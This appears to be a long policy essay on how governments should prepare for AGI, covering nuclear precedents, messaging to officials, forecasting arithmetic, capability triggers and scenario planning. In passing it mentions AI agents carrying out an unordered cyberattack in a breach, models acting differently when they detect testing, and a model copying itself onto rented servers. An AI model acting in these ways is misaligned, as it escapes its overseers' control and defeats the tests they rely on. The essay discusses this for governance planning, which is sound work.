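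In each country, the government was the only possible buyer of the bomb. That let Groves impose secrecy, and it meant that a government could end a programme by withdrawing support, as Germany largely did in 1942. Governments have less control over AI because developers have other customers. After the Pentagon stopped buying from Anthropic in 2026, the company's models became more popular with the public. To stop a developer, a government would have to use the law rather than withdraw funding.

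Nuclear inspectors can succeed because a bomb needs a rare material that takes huge plants to produce, whereas a laboratory that makes anthrax for a weapon can look much like one that makes vaccines. AI resembles nuclear technology during training, because a frontier training run needs thousands of specialised chips. Haydn Belfield argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) that computing power could therefore support an international agency and a non-proliferation treaty for AI. After training, AI is more like biology, since models are easy to copy. Inspectors would also have to keep tightening their limits as training gets cheaper, while the amount of plutonium in a bomb changes much more slowly.

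The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the Non-Proliferation Treaty because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. The United States and China have a similar interest in keeping the most dangerous AI away from everyone else, which offers some hope that they could also reach an agreement. But they may have to agree much faster. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States did, and China tested its own after 19 years, while open-weight AI models have recently trailed the best closed ones in hacking by only a few months.

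Ord warned against treating the bomb as a guide to AI. In 2022, he hoped AI might avoid an arms race because the world was not on the brink of total war and AI wasn't a weapon. The war made the American bomb programme politically easy to justify, since the whole programme cost about as much as nine days of the country's war spending. Governments have no such justification now, but companies have funded AI anyway, so the absence of a world war slows AI much less than it would have slowed the bomb.

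## What to tell governments: dates, powers or dangers

Frisch and Peierls told the British government that a small amount of uranium could make a bomb, and the Allies later built one. People who brief governments on AGI also have to decide what to emphasise. The writer who argued in 2025 that states would probably take control of AGI pointed out that alerting officials to the power of an AGI that obeys its owner is separate from alerting them to the danger of one that doesn't. A briefing can also lead with a date, or propose a capability trigger, which is a commitment to act when AI systems show a stated ability, whatever the date.

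| Message | Example | Response it invites | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A date | "AGI is as likely as not by 2029" | Hurry | The date passes and officials stop listening |
| Power | "Whoever has AGI will dominate everyone else" | Build it first, or take control of it | It starts or speeds up a race |
| Danger | "Nobody knows how to control an AI much smarter than people" | Test, slow down, negotiate | Officials don't believe it, or remember only that AGI is powerful |
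| A capability trigger | "When AI can run a research project alone, inspectors go in" | Prepare now, act later | The test misses the ability, or nobody carries out the response |

The survey experiments on AI headlines can't show which of these messages works best on a minister.

### Power and danger

simeon_c (2022) points out in *AGI Timelines in Governance* that it is hard to explain why AGI is dangerous without explaining why it is powerful. A minister can then accept that AGI is powerful and ignore the danger. *AI pause governance advocacy might be net negative* says governments see AI as something like a gun that can kill but also makes money. A government that thinks this way will try to keep AI away from criminals and foreign spies, but it won't worry that AI might do harm on its own unless somebody explains how that could happen.

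Washington's response to Mythos fits this description. The June order dealt with hackers, and the export controls kept foreigners from accessing Anthropic's models. The companies' accord with Trump after the Hugging Face breach mentioned alignment, so officials had understood some of the warning about losing control, but only after agents had shown them what losing control meant.

In the formal race model, officials take fewer risks to win if they think a disaster would be far worse than losing. A warning about danger therefore has to make clear that the winning country would be in as much danger from a disaster as the losing one. *Warning shots*, a 2026 essay, uses this point to argue that governments could act without a catastrophe to prompt them. Politicians could usually wait for a disaster before dealing with earlier risks, because their own lives weren't at stake. But a single AI incident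 could kill everyone, including them, so politicians who understood this would treat the risk as seriously as a possible war.

The essay's main precedent is that governments grasped the destructive potential of nuclear weapons before anyone had detonated one. This is a poor precedent because those governments then built the weapons, which threaten their owner only once somebody else has them too. A closer parallel is the wartime fear that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere, which would have killed the bomb's builders too. Compton thought that outcome worse than a Nazi victory. One commenter on the essay also doubted that people would reason their way to fear of extinction, arguing that most beliefs of this kind are emotional. The commenter recommended vivid scenarios instead, but Vance read one and talked about China.

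Briefers can choose evidence that shows the danger of AI without promoting the power it offers. The Hugging Face breach is a good example, because the agents carried out an attack that their developer hadn't ordered. A general who hears about it learns that developers can lose control of their systems, which gives little reason to acquire more of them.

### How a sound forecast can look like a false alarm

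Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in any year in which it hasn't yet arrived. The chance that it arrives within three years is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. In the other 51% of cases, officials remember the forecaster as somebody who frightened them for no reason, even though the forecast may have been right. The chance that AGI still won't have arrived after five years is 33%.

Three years without AGI should lower a minister's trust in this forecaster, but not by much. Suppose the minister began by thinking the forecaster was as likely to be right as a sceptic who put the chance of AGI at 2% a year. The chance of three years without AGI was 51% if the forecaster was right and 94% if the sceptic was. The minister's confidence in the forecaster should therefore fall from 50% to 0.51 ÷ (0.51 + 0.94), or 35%. After ten years without AGI, it should be down to 12%.

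People rarely update this carefully. Sriram Krishnan felt deceived when one of the creators of *AI 2027* merely moved his estimate. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, written by a sceptic, gives as one reason to doubt short timelines that some well-known forecasters have predicted AGI too early before. This is a fair criticism of forecasters who were confident in a date, but not of those who gave it a one-in-five chance.

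Politicians also repeat dates without the probabilities. At a Senate subcommittee hearing in September 2024, the chair, Richard Blumenthal, said of AGI that "one to three years has been the latest prediction", TIME reported. If AGI hasn't arrived by September 2027, opponents of regulation will be able to quote him, though he was only passing on the most alarming of several forecasts.

Forecasters can protect themselves by writing down in advance how likely it is that nothing will happen. They can also make shorter-term predictions, such as which tests the next models will pass. Nobody can build a record of predicting AGI, because it arrives only once, but officials can check shorter-term predictions every few months. For example, officials learned within a year from AISI's failed prediction about its Zero Energy test that hacking ability was growing faster than their own experts expected.

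Another error is to treat the median date as a deadline after which work is useless. *Enough about AI timelines* describes people who dropped promising projects because the results would peak in 2029, then spent months looking for faster but worse ones. Under the forecast of a 20% chance of AGI each year, the median is about three years and one month away. An inspectorate that takes three years to set up would still have a 51% chance of being ready before AGI arrives.

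### Do officials need a date?

In July 2022 Miles Brundage, who then worked on policy at OpenAI, argued in *Why AGI timeline research discourse might be overrated* that people worried about AI focused too much on dates. He thought forecasters had already shown that AGI this century was a serious possibility, and that a slightly better survey wouldn't persuade anyone who still dismissed it. He also argued that most of the useful work was the same across a reasonable range of dates. Governments needed competent staff, serious regulation and better ways to assess risks whether AGI was close or decades off. In his view, showing policymakers what AI could already do was usually enough to persuade them.

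Brundage also drew on his own experience. In 2020 he and his colleagues were confident that language and image models would improve a lot by 2022. They were right, but this didn't help them prepare very much. They still had to study each system once it existed, coordinate with other organisations, and explain the risks to people who had ignored the earlier forecasts.

The best reply came from a commenter who pointed out that budgets depend on when AGI is expected. If a measure helps only if AGI arrives within ten years, doubling the chance of that doubles the amount worth spending on it. A technology that takes 30 years to develop loses more than half its value if the median forecast puts AGI 20 years away, because AGI will probably come first. Brundage accepted that decisions to fund a laboratory or buy computing power might depend more on timelines than the policies he had in mind do.

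Five months later simeon_c disagreed with him about policy too, arguing that national laws take years, so someone who expects AGI in five to ten years should concentrate on persuading the companies. With fifteen to twenty years, simeon_c thought it made more sense to work with governments and build ties with Chinese researchers. The first reply objected that nobody should have a single "timeline", because a bet on one date looks good only to people who are far too sure of it. In response, simeon_c agreed that large funders should plan for the whole range of dates, but said that an individual or a small organisation can't, and needs a year by which to have solved its part of the problem.

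A government is more like the large funder because it can both write an emergency order in case AGI comes in 2028 and train inspectors in case it comes in 2038. Dates should affect how it divides its money between the two, but they matter much less to whether it should inspect AI companies at all.

Brundage has since changed his mind because he came to think that most policymakers won't act unless they believe a problem is urgent, just as they failed to act on warnings about pandemics before Covid-19. In *Time's Up for AI Policy* (December 2024), he wrote that AI better than people in nearly every cognitive domain was almost certain to arrive within a few years. He wanted comprehensive American regulation by the end of 2025, and said there was no time for "100 more blue-ribbon commissions".

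The year 2025 ended without comprehensive regulation. Advocates can lose credibility by setting a deadline for action, just as they can by predicting a date for AGI. If the deadline passes without action, they must either say it is too late or set another. Brundage's first argument was the better guide to what governments should do, though his second better explains what gets them to act.

### Do AGI forecasts serve the companies?

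Some critics think AGI forecasts are a way to raise money and influence laws. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) contrasts ordinary hype, which fades when a product disappoints, with "deep hype", which promises to transform civilisation at some uncertain time and so can't be checked now. AGI always seems close enough to justify fast investment and light regulation, but too far away for anyone to have to deliver it. The paper argues that predicted dates often follow funding rounds and competition between companies. Executives who warn of catastrophe also gain, because they can present themselves as the people best able to prevent it and then help write the rules.

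In April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion, a record for a private technology start-up, to pursue AGI, which experts can't agree how to define. Belsunces Gonçalves also cites reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to count AGI as achieved once it generated at least $100 billion in profits. A government could check profits against that definition, but it wouldn't learn what such a system could do.

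The evidence that companies move their dates to suit investors is weaker. Belsunces Gonçalves quotes a selection of statements and doesn't test whether the dates change around funding rounds. One of his examples, a forecast by DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, counts against him. In 2011 Legg put a 50% chance on AGI by 2028. If AGI were always just out of reach, that date should have slipped long ago, yet serious forecasters still think 2028 is possible. The paper also places the 2023 open letter calling for a pause just after Sam Altman's Senate testimony, but the letter came almost two months earlier.

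The events of 2026 are a better test of whether companies promote AGI to keep regulation light, because companies with that aim shouldn't ask for strict rules. In June Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law, and in September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. The Trump administration preferred voluntary measures, so neither company needed to ask for binding rules to avoid stricter federal ones.

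Belsunces Gonçalves could answer that companies exert power by shaping regulation as well as by fighting it. That may be true, but it makes his theory very hard to refute, because asking for rules and opposing them both count as evidence for it. It is more useful to look at which companies the rules would burden. OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024 on the grounds that the federal government should regulate frontier AI, and a federal law could replace stricter state laws. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, but it had already been publishing a safety framework, so one of the law's main duties required little extra work. However, the heaviest duties in California and New York apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million, which is the opposite of what a large company would have asked for if it wanted to burden its smaller rivals.

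The record therefore counts against the claim that AGI forecasts are just a way to avoid regulation, but companies may still be asking mainly for rules they find acceptable. In 2026, Amodei wrote that people who wanted to handle AI responsibly could see where it was heading, but that anyone who looked only at what it could do at the time saw something like the latest consumer app or cryptocurrency. He said this made it hard to persuade most policymakers that AI needed anything but a laissez-faire approach. His account flatters Anthropic, but it describes Washington in 2025 quite well.

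A self-interested forecast can still be correct. One critic of industry forecasts accepted that AGI might be close but complained that governments were planning around whatever scenario Altman described instead of weighing research from across the field. Von der Leyen's 2025 forecast had this fault, but governments can now also draw on AISI's tests and METR's report.

### Silence or publicity

Some people who feared AGI used to think it safer not to tell governments about it. In December 2022 simeon_c advised readers who expected AGI before 2030 not to tell the general public about its risks. Publicity might persuade governments to enter the race sooner, and defence ministries have a poor record of caring whether a powerful technology is dangerous. If AGI were further off, governments would find out about its power anyway, so warnings would do less harm.

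The author gave a 60% chance that this advice, to avoid publicity, is more promising if AGI arrives before 2030 than if it arrives later. That is different from a 60% chance that publicity does harm. Someone could think publicity is a good idea in both cases, but slightly less good if AGI arrives before 2030, and still accept the figure. Another reader complained that such numbers leave out what matters most, which is how much better one strategy is than the other. A figure of 60% also means the author was not very sure even of the comparison.

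A novelist with a forthcoming book about AGI risk objected strongly. The novelist argued that anyone able to build AGI was probably already trying to, and that a shared understanding of the danger was the best hope of slowing them down. AI researchers might stop seeing themselves as heroes, the novelist added, if the public came to see their work as reckless. The novelist cited Vladimir Putin's 2017 remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world as evidence that states were already interested.

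The author replied that Putin probably hadn't meant AGI, and another participant noted that Putin had been encouraging a group of schoolchildren to study science. Until ChatGPT, most officials and executives knew almost nothing about large language models. The biggest training runs probably cost less than $200 million, so even France could have sped up AGI considerably by spending $50 billion. The author was willing to warn scientists, whose opinion matters most to other researchers, but not the public. The novelist doubted that anyone could warn scientists without also warning the public, since journalists read scientific papers.

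The author was right that governments had much more money than they were using, and the novelist was right that governments are more interested in AI progress than in warnings. ChatGPT had come out less than three weeks before the post. Within a year, the leaders of the AI industry had signed a statement about extinction and 28 countries had met at Bletchley Park. A third writer had been slightly against talking to governments about AGI, but changed position completely because ChatGPT had already started a race.

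simeon_c also wrote that the advice to stay silent held only while governments knew little about AGI, and that once officials were discussing it, talking about accidents was probably a good strategy. By November 2024 a congressional commission was recommending a Manhattan Project for AGI, and two years later the American president had made "super intelligence" an official term. Silence now would make the problem worse, because company leaders and politicians would go on describing AGI's power while the people most worried about its dangers said nothing.

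Many officials may still not have heard the warning properly. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 argument for more publicity, estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk from AI. This is one campaigner's guess, and it is probably less accurate for Washington since the summer's break-ins. But a minister may well have heard many speeches about AI without discussing how a developer would notice losing control of a model.

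### The unilateralist's curse

Even when most people who know about a danger would prefer to keep quiet, one of them can reveal it. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). It arises when several well-meaning people could each take an action that affects everyone, and each judges its value separately. Whoever overestimates its value the most will take it, so the group acts too often.

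Suppose ten researchers are each considering whether to tell a defence ministry that a small lead in AGI would decide the next war. Telling the ministry would do harm, but each researcher independently has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it would help. If each decides alone, the chance that at least one tells the ministry is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If they agree to tell it only when at least six are in favour, the chance falls to about one in 7,000.

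Bostrom and colleagues therefore recommend that people in this position defer to the group, for example by taking a vote or asking why others with the same information have chosen not to act. This is hard, as Szilard found when a single team in Paris defeated his attempt to keep uranium research secret.

The curse is a weaker argument against warning governments than it first appears. People who read the same forums are likely to make the same mistakes, so a vote among them is less reliable than the calculation suggests. Deferring to a group can also keep everyone quiet when the group is wrong. And the curse applies only when one person can do something that nobody can undo, which is no longer true of the general warning that AGI may be near and dangerous. It is still true of new and specific claims, such as a private estimate that two hostile rivals are almost level. The race model suggests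 that this can be the most dangerous thing to reveal.

### Capability triggers

Unlike a predicted date, a capability trigger doesn't expire. A government's promise to inspect any developer whose model can run a research project by itself would be as useful in 2035 as in 2027. Some developers have voluntarily made promises of this type, which they call if-then commitments. Mengesha and colleagues stress that such a commitment specifies who will act, and how, without requiring anyone to predict when.

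The Federation of American Scientists recommends that American agencies define advanced AI in this way. Participants at its meeting in the Capitol thought that benchmarks such as the law school entrance exam were poor guides to strategic risk. They were more interested in whether a system can automate much of research and development, work on its own for long periods, or contribute meaningfully to military decisions. The federation suggests pairing each definition with signposts officials can watch for as AI approaches it.

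A trigger needs a response as well as a threshold. When OpenAI's model passed AISI's Zero Energy test, no rule required the company to do anything. Tests can also fail to show what a model can do, particularly if the model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. A dangerous ability may first appear inside a company's laboratory, where no official is monitoring for it.

Governments also need some idea of how fast AI is improving to know where to set the threshold. Suppose officials want inspectors in place before AI can complete research tasks that take a person a month, or about 160 working hours, and recruiting and training the inspectors takes 18 months. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every six months, it will double three times while they prepare, so they have to start when AI can do 20-hour tasks. If it doubles every four months, they have to start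 at about seven hours. With a trigger, officials don't have to name the year AGI will arrive, but they will still act too late if they underestimate how fast AI is improving.

### Planning without a forecast

Participants at the Capitol meeting heard that forecasts of AGI had often been wrong, and that many experts kept moving their predicted dates earlier. They broadly agreed that this uncertainty made early planning more important. They favoured "no-regrets" steps, preparations that would be worthwhile whenever AGI arrives. According to the Federation of American Scientists, these could include war games about AI systems that escape control, a secure way for companies to report incidents, and a coordinating centre modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center, which brings together intelligence from different agencies. Panellists were sceptical of a Manhattan Project for AI because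 so much of the research is private and international.

Uncertainty strengthens the case for preparing only when preparation takes few resources compared with the harm of being unprepared. War games easily meet this condition. A new coordinating centre meets it less clearly, because it needs staff who could be doing other work and may compete with existing agencies for information. A government could therefore regret creating one, and calling it "no-regrets" also gives a busy minister no reason to start this year.

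Governments need a way to choose between such steps. Mengesha and colleagues propose one that adapts methods planners have used for defence and for flood protection in the Netherlands. It doesn't begin by ranking risks by likelihood.

The planners first write a library of scenarios in four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-enabled biological threats and AI-enabled cyberattacks. Within each class they vary three features, such as whether the harm was intended. Each feature has two settings, which gives eight combinations. They look for a scenario to fit every combination so that the library doesn't just cover what people currently fear.

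Then they list the capabilities a government might need. Each combines an action with a target, such as containing a model already in use. For instance, if an unreleased model copied itself onto rented cloud computers today, officials would need to know who would detect it, which agency would be in charge, and what legal power would let them shut the computers down.

Raters next judge each capability in each scenario. They ask whether it applies, whether the government could use it in time, and whether anything else could replace it. They also score its effectiveness and its side effects from 1 to 3. A government can then apply whichever rule matches its priorities.

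| Rule | A capability counts in a scenario if |
|---|---|
| No regret | it applies, scores at least 2 for effectiveness and doesn't have the worst side effects |
| Decisive only | it scores 3 for effectiveness and doesn't have the worst side effects |
| Do no harm | it scores at least 2 for effectiveness and has the mildest side effects |
| No substitute | nothing can replace it and it scores at least 2 for effectiveness |
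| Worst case | it meets the "no substitute" rule in a scenario that threatens humanity's existence |

In a pilot, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under most of the rules. If that result holds up, a government could start on both before its ministers agree how much risk to accept. The main exception was the rule that counts only decisive capabilities. Mobilising institutions was decisive in 4% of scenarios, while containing deployed models was decisive in 32%. Loss-of-control scenarios needed up to 12 of the 13 rated capabilities, with no substitute for any of them, so one gap could make the whole response fail. Existing agencies seemed better able to improvise against biological threats and cyberattacks.

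These results illustrate the method and shouldn't guide a budget. The team rated only 13 of its 65 capabilities, rated none more than twice, and did the rating itself, with some experiments using language models. The method also still relies partly on prediction. It gives every scenario equal weight, so a far-fetched one counts as much as a likely one, and the team found that its library fits rapid AI progress better than slow progress. A sceptical finance ministry would want to know whether a different library would produce the same ranking. Still, a minister can act on a list of missing legal powers without settling when AGI will arrive.

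### Drafting laws before the next warning shot

Some advocates expect governments to take strong action only after another shock, and want to have laws ready when it comes. Rob Wiblin, on the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks willingness to act could soon be 10 or 100 times greater than it is now. He thinks the next shock might be a breach like the one at Hugging Face that interrupts services people use every day, or in the worst case a pandemic caused by an AI. He wants people to draft excellent legislation while they still have time to think.

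Wiblin expects three things to change after a severe incident. Legislators have so far tried to make AI safer while interfering with companies as little as possible, but an angry public might want interference for its own sake. The typical legislator in the debate would know much less about AI than the legislators who work on it today. And politicians would need a message simple enough to explain to everyone, which he guesses will be "ban superintelligence".

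Environmental law offers some support for preparing a draft law and waiting for a crisis. *On using crises to shift political will for AI* lists laws that followed visible disasters, including Britain's Clean Air Act after the Great Smog of London and the American Superfund programme after toxic waste contaminated Love Canal. It also gives the Montreal Protocol as a counterexample, because countries began to repair the ozone layer under it before many people had felt any harm. Governments signed it in 1987, two years after British scientists reported a hole over Antarctica. Measuring a growing danger was enough to get governments to act, at least on a problem with few producers and available substitutes.

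The shock may also never come in a useful form. Leicht argues in *Against Wake-Up Calls* that AI's effects may become more likely without becoming more dramatic. Most early incidents would then interest specialists but never make national headlines. If he is right, advocates who save their best proposals for a shock will wait too long. A draft is useful whether or not a shock comes, because Congress can attach parts of it to a defence bill in an ordinary year.

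The greater risk is a bad law passed in a hurry. According to *Lessons from the Iraq War for AI policy*, no faction dominated President Bush's foreign policy before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and he paid the subject little attention. One faction already wanted to topple hostile regimes, and after the attacks it could make its case to a frightened president and public. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act within 45 days, which included surveillance powers that officials had wanted for years. After an AI disaster, other groups besides safety advocates will have draft laws ready. Intelligence agencies may want control of the best models, and companies may want a law that protects them from lawsuits.

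Drafting early makes it easier to avoid these mistakes. If a bill is published before an emergency, opponents can point out its flaws while the sponsor can still fix them. The drafters can turn "ban superintelligence" into rules an inspector could check, such as a limit on computing power and a list of abilities that a model must not have. They can also let the courts review emergency powers and give those powers an expiry date. An expiry date doesn't guarantee that a power will end, though. The PATRIOT Act had expiry dates for 16 of its provisions, and in 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent.
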